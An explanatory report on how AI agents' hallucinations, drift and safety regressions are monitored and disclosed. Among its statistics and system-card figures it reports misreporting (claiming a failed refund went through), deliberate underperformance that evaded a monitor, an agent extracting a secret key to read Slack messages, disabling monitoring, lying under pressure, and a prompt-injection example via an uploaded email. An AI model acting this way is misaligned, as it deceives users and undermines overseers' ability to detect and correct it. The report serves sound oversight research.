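# What Vendors Disclose About Hallucination, Drift and Safety Regressions in Deployed AI Agents

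## What can go wrong in a deployed agent, and who is in a position to know

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, instructions and memory to carry out tasks in several steps with limited human involvement. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. Some of the ways agents fail have no close parallel in older software. An agent can state a falsehood in fluent prose. Its behaviour can change from one month to the next while its name and version number stay the same. An upgrade that makes it better at its job can also make it easier to misuse.

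An agent usually involves more than one company. The model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the language model. The vendor sells the agent as a product, built on its own model or another company's. The operator deploys it for customers or staff. All of them collect data on how the agent behaves and publish a small part of it. Each sees a different part of what the agent does, so how much a reader can conclude from a published figure depends on which company recorded it.

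### The layers of an agent

According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an agent differs from a chatbot in that it works in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes or needs a person's input. Anthropic divides an agent into a model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), tools, and an environment that determines which files and systems the agent can reach. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness more broadly to include the software that maintains state and resumes unfinished work. Tracing a failure to its cause is easier with a slightly finer division into the model, the system prompt (standing instructions from the vendor or operator), the tools, the memory and the user data.

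A parcel company might use an agent, built on another company's model, to answer customers about late and lost deliveries. Under its system prompt, the agent can offer up to £50 in compensation and must refer larger claims to a person. It uses tools to look up tracking records and issue refunds. Its memory holds notes from earlier conversations, and its user data is the customer's account and whatever the customer types or uploads.

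A change in any one of these can alter what the customer gets. If the developer switches to a newer model that treats the £50 cap as the normal payment, refunds will rise even though the parcel company has changed nothing. An employee who adds a line to the system prompt asking for a warmer tone could cause the agent to apologise for losses that the company has not admitted. If the tracking system starts returning a blank field instead of "out for delivery", the agent may tell customers that their parcels are missing. An outdated note in memory can lead the agent to keep offering an expired discount to a single customer. User data can cause problems even when no company has changed anything. For example, a customer can upload an email with a hidden instruction to approve the claim. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection, and Anthropic acknowledges that its layers of defence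 do not guarantee protection against it.

In January 2024, the delivery company DPD's chatbot swore at a customer. "An error occurred after a system update yesterday," DPD told the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) reported, and the company disabled the AI element of the service. That comment gives the timing of the fault but not its source, which could have been a new model, an edited prompt or a missing filter.

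*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) provides some measured evidence of how much the layers around a model matter. It compares 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half through the ChatGPT website and half through the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. A second language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, and research assistants graded every reply. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 behaved worse on the website, but the gap was smaller. The team assumed, based on OpenAI's documentation, that the website and the API used the same model. If so, the differences came from the layers around it. The study tested chatbots,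 and an agent with tools and memory has more layers that can differ.

### Hallucination, drift and safety regression

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the system presents as fact, such as a delivery date that the parcel agent invents. The agent can also make a false report of work, which is an untrue statement about its own actions. For example, it can write that a refund has gone through when the refund tool returned an error.

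A model's accuracy doesn't determine how often it hallucinates, because it can also decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives figures for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A buyer who saw only the accuracy figures would have picked o4-mini, which hallucinated almost three times as often.

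Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a deployed system behaves, whether or not its name or version has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes the usual route: the provider updates the model's weights, its safety policies or the machinery that serves it, and leaves the API address as it was. That paper reserves the term for unintended changes that can break what an application expects. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, uses a broader and more neutral measure:

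$$D = \frac{\text{number of test requests with } \mathrm{old}(x) \neq \mathrm{new}(x)}{\text{number of test requests}}$$

$x$ is a request from a test set, and $\mathrm{old}(x)$ and $\mathrm{new}(x)$ are the types of outcome the system gives it before and after an update: answer, abstain, escalate to a person, or authorise an action. Drift, $D$, is the share of requests whose outcome type changes. Suppose the parcel company replays 1,000 stored requests after an update. Thirty claims that the old version refused now go to a person, and twenty that used to go to a person now get an automatic refund, so drift is 5%. The first thirty changes may well be improvements and the other twenty a danger, so *RADE* treats a nonzero value as a reason to inspect the changed requests, not as a failure in itself.

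If the new version answers the same questions as before but gets the delivery dates wrong, hallucination rises while $D$ stays at zero, because no outcome type has changed. $D$ also picks up random variation, since language models do not always answer the same question the same way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which a single version disagreed with itself at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Those rates come from different tasks, but the parcel company's 5% could also include such variation, so the company would have to run the old version against itself before attributing the 5% to the update.

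Drift need not involve hallucination at all. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and the balance between harmful and helpful conduct reversed. What they graded was flattery, escalation, pushback and the like, and only some of that turns on whether a statement is true. (Some researchers also use "drift" for decay within one long run of interactions. *Agent Drift* (2026) does so, with figures from a simulation, and the phenomenon is a different one.)

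A safety regression is a worse result on a safety measure than the previous version gave under comparable conditions. Keeping the conditions comparable is most of the difficulty, because a new test set or grader can produce a worse score from an unchanged system. An agent can also regress on safety while its general competence improves. A new model might apply the parcel company's compensation rules more accurately but also obey hidden instructions in uploaded emails more readily. A test that covered only the rules would show an improvement and miss the regression. A system can also be unsafe without having regressed. On the website, ChatGPT-5 showed about a third as much negative behaviour as ChatGPT-4o, yet Kirgis and colleagues still found it sycophantic and slow to contradict the user.

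### Who sees what

Suppose the refund tool returns an error and the parcel agent nevertheless tells the customer that £40 is on its way.

The model developer handles the model's input and output text, so the contradiction may pass through its systems, but it does not see whether the money arrived. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes this limit unusually clearly. Anthropic could study single tool calls (requests by the model to use a tool) from its customers' agents, but it had no reliable way to join separate API requests into one session. It also could not tell whether the financial trades that its model Claude ordered were real, or whether a person later checked the agent's work. With Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic sells itself, it could follow whole sessions. How much a developer can see therefore depends heavily on whether it is also the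 agent's vendor.

A vendor that builds on another company's model can see its own orchestration code, which passes messages between the model, tools and memory. It knows which prompt was live, which tool failed and how often the agent retried. It cannot inspect the model, and if the developer changes the model without changing its name, the vendor may learn of it from its own tests or from customer complaints. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about business agents and calls the result a joint product of platform and business user.

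The operator learns that the £40 refund is missing when the customer complains. It can confirm from its ledger that the refund was never sent, and only it knows what the mistake cost, but it may have no log that explains the mistake. Complaints are a skewed sample of failures, since many people who receive a wrong answer never discover it or never report it.

Combined, these records would give a complete picture, but the companies seldom combine them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gathers practitioners' views through three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Participants described an "information asymmetry in monitoring", in which developers do not learn how customers use a model unless the deploying company monitors that use and passes the information on. Logs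 may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share, contracts with business customers may forbid sharing, and participants saw little incentive to report incidents. These are practitioners' reports, not measurements, but they agree with Anthropic's account of its own blind spots.

Outsiders have the least information. They can buy access and test a product, as Kirgis and colleagues did, but this shows only how it handles their test cases, not how it treats its users. To learn how it behaves at scale, they depend on company reports, which Kirgis and colleagues say independent evaluators "must take at face value". Exceptions are rare and limited. In one pilot, Anthropic let outside researchers set up analyses of real user data, covering about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations each for Stanford and Oxford and about 250,000 Claude Code conversations for METR, an organisation that evaluates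 AI models. Anthropic excluded all data from Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the pilot would not cover an agent like the parcel company's, which runs on the API.

### How the information gets out

Companies disclose failures through several channels. Developers publish a system card with a release to report their safety tests and safeguards. Vendors issue release notes that list changes to a product. A company's status page shows whether its service is running, which has little to do with whether its answers are true. After a serious fault, a company may publish a postmortem explaining what went wrong, why, and what it changed. Vendors advertise product metrics, such as the share of customer queries that an agent resolves without a person. Companies, officials or members of the public can also file an incident report, which describes one harmful or dangerous event and goes to an authority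 or database under set criteria.

DPD's two-sentence comment was none of these, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) did record the event in its AI incident monitor. The entry, *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), classifies the case as a malfunction that harmed the company's reputation. The customer was a London musician who had been testing the bot's limits while he looked for a missing parcel. If he had kept the exchange to himself, there might have been no entry. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe complained that incident monitoring relies on news coverage in this way.

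### Counts and rates

The DPD entry adds one to a count of incidents, which grows with use even when the system gets no worse. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If each user had run into errors as often as before, the number of errors would have doubled too. To learn whether an agent has become less reliable, a reader needs the rate of errors, meaning the number that occurred divided by the number of times one could have occurred. People outside DPD can't calculate that rate for its chatbot because they don't know how many conversations it handled without swearing.

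The choice of denominator can change the gap between two models' error rates. In OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, two models gave false answers to 26% and 75% of all questions. Excluding the questions on which they abstained raises the rates to 54% and 76%, and the gap narrows from 49 percentage points to 22. Both calculations are legitimate, but the first gives the risk that a question leads to a false answer, while the second gives the risk that an answer, once given, is false.

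The unit of measurement matters as much for agents. Anthropic found that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That rate is low, but it amounts to about 8,000 actions. Because Anthropic sampled by tool call, tasks with many calls weigh more than tasks with few. For example, an agent might complete ten coding tasks of 100 calls each, with no irreversible actions, and 90 customer-service tasks of two calls each, with one call in each task sending an email. Irreversible actions would then make up 7.6% of calls but occur in 90% of tasks.

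Vendors also need to state whose requests went into a figure and over what period. Anthropic's sample came from its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. It covered only Anthropic's customers, nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and some of the riskiest activity appeared to be security testing rather than real work. Claude labelled the calls and made some errors. The parcel company sends emails to customers all day, so it could not use that 0.8% to estimate its own risk.

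## How running agents are monitored and what the data can show

A company monitors a running agent by recording what it does, checking some or all of the records for failures, and counting the failures found. Each step affects the measured failure rate. The rate will be too high if the company checks only the conversations customers complain about, and too low if its checks miss half the failures.

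### The trace of one task

Suppose again that the parcel agent promises a customer £40 after the refund tool has returned an error. The company's monitoring software keeps a trace of the task, which is a timed record made up of spans, one for each step. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software monitoring data, is developing a format for language models and agents. With the fields in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the trace could look like this:

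| Span | What happens | What the trace can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Agent invoked | The customer's message arrives | Agent name and version, conversation ID |
| Model call | The model asks for the tracking record | Model requested, model that answered, amount of text processed |
| Tool call | The tracking system confirms the loss | Tool name, arguments, result |
| Model call | The model asks for a £40 refund | Same fields as the first model call |
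| Tool call | The refund tool fails | Error type: timeout |
| Model call | The model tells the customer that £40 is on its way | Reason for stopping: normal end |

OpenTelemetry's format has separate fields for the model that a company's software requested and the model that responded. In its example, the software requests "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613". A company that stores both names can see when a general name starts to point to a new version, but not when the developer changes a version without renaming it. The same fields work for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a company that switches developers can keep its records in one format. The format may still change, since its official status is "Development".

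OpenTelemetry makes recording message text optional and warns that the text is likely to contain personal information. Without the text, the trace shows a refund call that timed out and a model call that ended normally. The trace would look the same if the agent had told the customer that the refund had failed.

A trace can also carry a quality score. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises its customers to attach the results of hallucination checks to spans so that they can search by quality, cost and speed together. The format only provides a place for the score, so the company running the agent still has to decide which conversations to check and who or what will check them.

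### Signals and samples

Reading every trace by hand would take too long, so companies look for signals that something went wrong. Tool errors are easy to count, but many are harmless, such as a timeout that the agent reports accurately. Escalations to a person rise when an agent has trouble with its tasks, but they also rise when someone edits the system prompt to make it more cautious. A customer's complaint that a refund never arrived is a clearer signal, but it comes only after the customer has waited for the money. OpenAI also uses user reports, building a test from ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), error rates on that test should be much higher than in ordinary use because the flagged conversations are especially prone to hallucination.

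The same bias arises when a company checks a larger share of suspicious conversations than of others. Suppose the parcel company handles 15,000 conversations a month and escalates 750 of them to a person. Staff read 200 of the escalated conversations and find false statements in 40, then read 200 of the other 14,250 and find false statements in two. Pooling the samples gives 42 failures in 400 conversations, or 10.5%. Weighting each sample by the traffic it represents gives 20% of 750 plus 1% of 14,250, or about 290 failures, which is just under 2% of all conversations. Nearly half of those failures are in conversations that were not escalated.

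A uniform sample, in which every conversation has the same chance of selection, needs no such weighting. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues for OpenAI, used uniform samples of eligible ChatGPT traffic, about 1.3 million conversations in all. The study included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and all employee, Enterprise, API and Codex traffic (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent). Its rates therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT use and provide little evidence about business agents.

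### Judge errors

Because people cannot label samples of this size, companies use a model judge, a language model that labels another model's outputs. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5 Thinking a fixed set of instructions for each type of misbehaviour and had it label the last reply in each conversation. The misbehaviour rate is the number of flagged replies divided by the number judged. Williams and colleagues validated the judges but acknowledge that the labels may be imperfect.

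When failures are rare, even a good judge can produce mostly false flags. Suppose 30 in every 100,000 turns are bad, and the judge catches 90% of the bad turns and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones. It would then flag 27 bad turns and about 100 good ones, so only about 21% of its flags would be correct.

If the company knows how often the judge errs, it can correct the rate:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

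Here $p$ is the true share of turns that are bad and $q$ is the share that the judge flags. The judge flags a share $s$ of bad turns (its sensitivity) and a share $f$ of good turns (its false-positive rate). Adding the flags on bad and good turns gives $q = sp + f(1 - p)$, and solving for $p$ gives the formula. In the example, $q$ is 0.00127, $f$ is 0.001 and $s$ is 0.9, so $p$ is 0.0003, or 30 in 100,000.

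The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of $s$ and $f$. If the judge's false-positive rate were 0.08%, the same 127 flags would imply 52 bad turns in 100,000. At 0.12% they would imply 8, and at 0.13% the formula gives a negative number. To estimate $f$ to within 0.02 percentage points, the company would need people to check about 96,000 good turns. Estimating $s$ is hard because bad turns are rare. A random sample of 100,000 turns contains only about 30 bad ones, and a judge that catches 27 of 30 could have a true sensitivity between about 74% and 97%.

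Human review of the flags would remove the 100 false ones, but the company would still count only 27 of the 30 failures. Reviewers would have to read about 33,000 unflagged turns, on average, to find one of the three failures the judge missed. Companies can instead stage failures and measure how many the judge catches, although staged failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

OpenAI's tests suggest that sensitivity varies greatly with the type of failure. In one test, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to attack a planted target during a hacking exercise. A monitor that could see the model's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers) caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform deliberately, the first layer of the company's production monitor caught almost no cases on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and fewer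 than half on coding tasks. When OpenAI also told the model to evade detection, the share caught on coding tasks fell to 2.1%. A company that used one value of $s$ for all these behaviours would get some of its corrected rates badly wrong.

Sensitivity can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI found that Astra writes shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and often leaves out the evidence that a monitor needs. Suppose the judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% with a new model while the true failure rate stays at 30 in 100,000. A company that kept using 90% in the formula would get 20 in 100,000, and could report that failures had fallen by a third. A drop in flags alone can't show whether the new model behaves better or the monitor misses more of its failures.

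### How much traffic it takes to detect a change

To detect drift or a safety regression in production traffic, a company compares failure rates from two periods. The rates will differ somewhat by chance, so it needs enough conversations to tell a real change from noise. The usual approximation is:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of conversations needed in each period, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the failure rates in the first and second periods. A $z_{\alpha/2}$ of 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (two-sided significance of 5%). A $z_{\beta}$ of 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ (80% power).

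The table gives $n$ for a judge that makes no errors and for the judge in the earlier example, which catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good conversations.

| Change in the true failure rate | Conversations per period, perfect judge | Conversations per period, imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 7% | about 2,200 | about 2,500 |
| 0.05% to 0.07% | about 235,000 | about 746,000 |

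Both changes are increases of 40%, but detecting the one in the rarer failure takes roughly a hundred times as many conversations. At 500 conversations a day, the parcel company could collect the 2,200 needed for the common failure in less than a week, but the 235,000 needed for the rare one would take more than 15 months for each period. The judge's errors barely affect the sample needed for the common failure, but they triple it for the rare one because false flags outnumber real ones. Small operators therefore can't detect changes in rare failures from their own traffic and depend on developers or large vendors to do so.

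The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent. If the parcel company instead labels ten turns from each conversation, and outcomes within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is the number of turns divided by 2.8. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A company that runs a test every week at the 5% level can expect two or three a year, even if its agent never changes.

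In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecast a change of exactly this size. It replayed past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. OpenAI tested for significance at the 10% level, without correcting for the number of categories tested. At that level, testing ten unchanged categories could produce one false positive on average. OpenAI also cautions that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. The increase may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than if it had passed a test at the usual 5% level with a correction for multiple tests.

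Finding a new kind of failure also takes a large sample. Williams and colleagues set their detection threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or three in 100,000 turns. A random sample of 100,000 turns has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a misbehaviour that common. With 2,200 turns, the chance is about 6%.

### Developers' monitoring programmes

OpenAI began by monitoring its own staff's use of coding agents. According to IT Brief Australia, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion, assigned it a category and severity level, and alerted staff to suspicious cases. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the system analysed tens of millions of coding tasks in its first five months. About 1,000 led to moderate-severity alerts, and none led to an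 alert at the highest level. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the figure is not a count of real failures.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it extended similar monitoring to cover outside customers whenever they use the model with tools. The monitor checks the conversation and the agent's chain of thought and actions for signs that the agent is going beyond the user's instructions, for example by moving sensitive data or making destructive changes. If it detects a potentially severe problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can read an explanation and decide whether to resume. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, which gives operators some of the information that only the developer had before.

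The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve actions in advance, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges. Its coverage also depends on how the customer connects to the model. Some API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI can check each of these requests and send an alert, but it can't link them into one task or pause the conversation automatically. Anthropic had the same problem in its study of customers' tool calls, although that study only measured past use.

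Outside companies that want to run their own monitor on Astra see only summaries of its reasoning, not the full chain of thought. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested the model before release, found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated hacking tasks.

OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised behaviour is also a poor measure of hallucination. If the parcel agent invents a delivery date, it misinforms the customer without taking any action the customer did not ask for. To catch the error, a vendor would need to separately check the date against the tracking record.

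OpenAI grades the behaviour it flags on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Its definitions apply to a simulation in which Astra carried out past coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, so the external monitor may not use the same levels. Most misaligned behaviour is low in severity, such as overstating confidence or claiming more success than the agent achieved. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting cloud data without approval and disabling monitoring systems. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. The monitor has assigned level 4 only by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor.

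In the simulation, the monitor flagged 13.62% of Astra's 54,218 tasks at level 1 or 2, and 34 tasks (0.063%) at level 3. The monitor almost certainly wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless tasks at level 3, since that rate would have produced about 54 false flags. But even a rate of 0.03% would account for about 16 of the 34. OpenAI describes four of the flagged cases, including one in which Astra extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. These cases show what kind of behaviour reaches level 3, but not what share of the flags were correct.

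OpenAI has also raised the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11. The longer list could produce more flags for an agent whose behavior hasn't changed, so the alert counts from early 2026 are not a baseline for later counts.

### How many organisations can measure output quality

Few operators have the resources of a model developer, and many say they can't measure how well their agents perform. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries by Splunk, which sells monitoring software. Fifty-six percent of respondents said they had no way to measure the quality of their agents' output. Although 85% considered it important to see when a model invents an answer, only 58% said they could reliably catch it.

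If both percentages cover all respondents, at least 14% said that they could reliably catch hallucinations and also that they could not measure output quality. Both can be true, because an engineer may spot false answers in daily work without knowing how often they occur. But a company in that position has no failure rate to publish or compare with last month's. The 58% who said they could reliably catch hallucinations were also rating their own ability, and Splunk could report that figure without testing it. Anyone who never notices a certain kind of false answer will tend to overestimate how many they catch.

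Splunk has a commercial interest in finding that companies need better monitoring. The figures also may not carry over to customer service, because the respondents mainly described agents that diagnose technical faults. Engineers can often check those agents' answers against the system being diagnosed, while the parcel company's customers have no such check.

Some obstacles are organisational. About half of the respondents said their monitoring tools were not designed for AI, and 38% said their organisation had not decided which team was responsible for a misbehaving agent. Cost is also an obstacle, as half had received an unexpectedly high bill for monitoring data during the year. Such bills give companies a reason to store fewer traces, which leaves them with smaller samples.

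### Reasons for keeping the data private

Companies that measure their agents' failures publish little of what they find. They can justify this by citing privacy, security, competition, liability and the risk that readers will misinterpret the results.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold traces, since a record of the parcel agent's work could include a customer's name, address and complaint, and removing the name may not be enough to hide who the customer is. It is a much weaker reason to withhold rates. Williams and colleagues published failure rates from about 1.3 million conversations without releasing the conversations. Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold rates when an operator is so small that a rare failure might point to one customer, or when a developer's business customers forbid it to keep any data. OpenAI has made such commitments to some customers and can't always explain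 to them why its monitor stopped a conversation, but it could still count the stops without keeping the text.

OpenAI says it keeps parts of its internal safeguards report private partly because some details could help attackers. That is a fair reason to hide a monitor's rules and the exact thresholds at which it acts. Whether to withhold sensitivity figures is harder to decide, because attackers could use them to learn which kinds of behaviour are likely to go undetected. But OpenAI published the near-zero detection rate for deliberate underperformance on the dangerous-knowledge test, so it evidently accepts some of that risk.

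A company may worry that competitors will use its data to estimate its traffic or identify its customers. It can avoid most of this risk by publishing failures per 100,000 turns and the sample size, neither of which reveals total traffic. A harder problem is that the first company to publish a failure rate may look worse than competitors that publish nothing. No company can solve this alone, so common reporting rules would help more than voluntary disclosure.

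Publishing failure rates beyond what the law requires could also give a claimant evidence that the company knew about a problem. But the company's internal records are also evidence of what it knew, and a court may be able to order it to produce them. Withholding the rates may still protect the company at the customer's expense, by delaying a claim or preventing one by a customer who never learns of the problem.

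The concern about misreading has the most support in the figures. A journalist could easily report the judge's 127 flags as 127 failures, or take the rate from a test of difficult cases as the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI repeatedly warns against the second mistake in its system cards. Two vendors' rates may also differ only because they use different judges. A vendor can reduce these risks by publishing the sampling method, the denominator and the judge's error rates with the result. If it doesn't know the judge's error rates, it can't be sure it is reading its own figure correctly.

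## What published hallucination rates measure

Developers publish some hallucination rates, mostly in the system cards that accompany new models. For models released within a year of each other, the rates a reader can find or calculate range from under 1% to almost 90%. Much of that range comes from differences between the tests. Most of the published figures come from four kinds of test.

| Test | What the model gets | Who grades | How the rate is calculated |
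|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | A factual question, with no search or other tools | A grader with a reference answer | Wrong answers, divided by all questions, by attempted questions or by questions not answered correctly |
| Supplied document | A text to summarise or answer from | A judge that compares the answer with the text | Answers with unsupported content, divided by all answers |
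| Representative conversations | Past prompts chosen to resemble ordinary use | A model judge that can search the web | False claims divided by all claims, or answers with a major error divided by all answers |
| Flagged conversations | Past prompts where users reported a factual error | Not specified in OpenAI's recent cards | Answers with any error, or answers that repeat the reported error, divided by all answers |

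### Closed-book questions and the choice of denominator

A closed-book test measures how many questions a model can answer correctly from its training alone, and how often it declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 includes results on AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that covers 41 topics from economically relevant fields. Without search or other tools, Sonnet 5 answered 46.9% of the questions correctly and 26.5% wrongly, and declined to answer 26.6%.

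With $C$ for correct answers, $W$ for wrong ones and $A$ for abstentions, the same results give three hallucination rates:

$$\frac{W}{C+W+A} = 26.5\% \qquad \frac{W}{C+W} = 36.1\% \qquad \frac{W}{W+A} = 49.9\%$$

As in the SimpleQA example, the 26.5% is the share of wrong answers among all questions, and the 36.1% is the share among attempted questions. Anthropic calls the 26.5% the most direct measure of factual hallucination. The 49.9% is the share of wrong answers among questions the model either got wrong or said it couldn't answer. Artificial Analysis uses this definition for the hallucination rate on its leaderboard, so a reader could find both 26.5% and roughly 50% for the same model on the same test.

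Changing the denominator can also reverse a ranking. Anthropic reports the share of wrong answers and a net score (correct minus wrong) for several other Claude models, and the remaining figures in this table can be calculated from those two.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 49% | about 16% | 35.0% | about 42% | about 69% |
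| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 26.5% | 36.1% | 49.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 73.4% | 5.7% | 20.9% | 22.2% | 78.6% |

Mythos 5 gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than Sonnet 5, so this test gives no reason to prefer Sonnet 5. Yet Mythos 5 has a far worse rate in the last column because, although there are only 26.6% of questions it does not answer correctly, it guesses at most of them. The last column is useful for judging whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the correct answer, but it is a poor guide to how often the model will mislead a user.

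The net score avoids this reversal, but it assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good. If a wrong answer instead does $\lambda$ times as much harm, and declining to answer does neither harm nor good, the model's value per question is $C - \lambda W$. Sonnet 5 gives slightly fewer correct answers than Sonnet 4.6, but its value is higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.25. Sonnet 5's value falls to zero when $\lambda$ reaches 1.8, and Mythos 5's when it reaches 3.5. Above 3.5, an operator would do better to send such questions to a person than to let either model answer from memory.

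Anthropic adds the unusual caveat that the Sonnet 5 results may partly reflect problems in the second half of the model's training run, which it had flagged as unhealthy.

Google has tended to report accuracy. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro includes a score on SimpleQA Verified, a closed-book test, and a combined score on FACTS, a set of tests that also covers search and supplied documents. Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers, as OpenAI's SimpleQA results showed.

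Anthropic's card also reports a "lying rate" from MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated belief when a user or system prompt pressures it. This differs from a hallucination rate because it doesn't count false statements that the model believes. Sonnet 5 contradicted its stated belief on 3.1% of 904 prompts and Mythos 5 on 8.6%, although Mythos 5 makes fewer factual errors.

### Supplied documents and missing inputs

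Closed-book results are weak evidence of how the parcel company's agent will perform, because it is supposed to read delivery dates from a tracking record rather than supply them from memory. A faithfulness test is closer to this task. The tester gives the model a document, asks it to summarise the document or answer questions from it, and checks whether the document supports the output. Vectara, which sells search and retrieval software, runs a public leaderboard based on summaries. A judge model compares each summary with its source, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that contain anything the source does not support.

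A faithfulness test measures whether an answer matches the agent's source material, even if that material is wrong. If a tracking record gives the wrong date and the agent repeats it, the test counts the answer as correct. If the agent adds a true fact from its training, such as a public holiday's date, the test may count it as a hallucination. This is often the right standard for customer service, because the operator can correct its records but not what the model learned in training.

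Anthropic tests something similar in simulated agent work. For each model, it runs about 2,900 sessions in which one model plays the users and can simulate tools, and another, Claude Mythos Preview, scores the transcript on several dozen qualities. One of these is "input hallucination", which means inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages. It is the measure in Anthropic's card closest to the parcel agent's typical error, and Sonnet 5 does better on it than Sonnet 4.6. But the result is an average score on a scale that goes up to 10, so an operator can't tell from it how often the error occurs. The average also depends on the mix of scenarios, because the judge scores nearly every session on every quality, including many sessions in which input hallucination is unlikely to come up. Anthropic recommends the scores mainly for comparing models.

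A hallucination rate can depend heavily on the instructions in the prompt. For its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the charts from questions about them and counted how often the model answered anyway. When the prompt required a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 Thinking answered 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. When OpenAI relaxed the format, the rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking fell to 54%, while the rate for GPT-5.1 Thinking barely changed, at 34.1%. OpenAI concluded that the newer model was prioritizing the format instruction over reporting that it could not see the chart.

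Anthropic found a similar case when it reviewed Sonnet 5's training data. A user asked for the total cost of three water heaters and told the model to reply with only the dollar figure. The model had no access to the price list. It called its estimates "pure speculation" in its reasoning, then answered "$8,400.00".

Operators often restrict what an agent can say in its replies. If a parcel company's system prompt tells the agent to reply with a delivery date and nothing else, the agent is not allowed to report that the date is missing. The resulting hallucinations would be caused as much by the prompt as by the model, and the developer's published rate would not include them.

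### OpenAI's rates on representative conversations

In 2025, OpenAI published something closer to a rate for ordinary use. It took prompts from ChatGPT traffic, had its models answer them, and gave the answers to a model judge. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results for GPT-5, gives these figures for models that could search the web:

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
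|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

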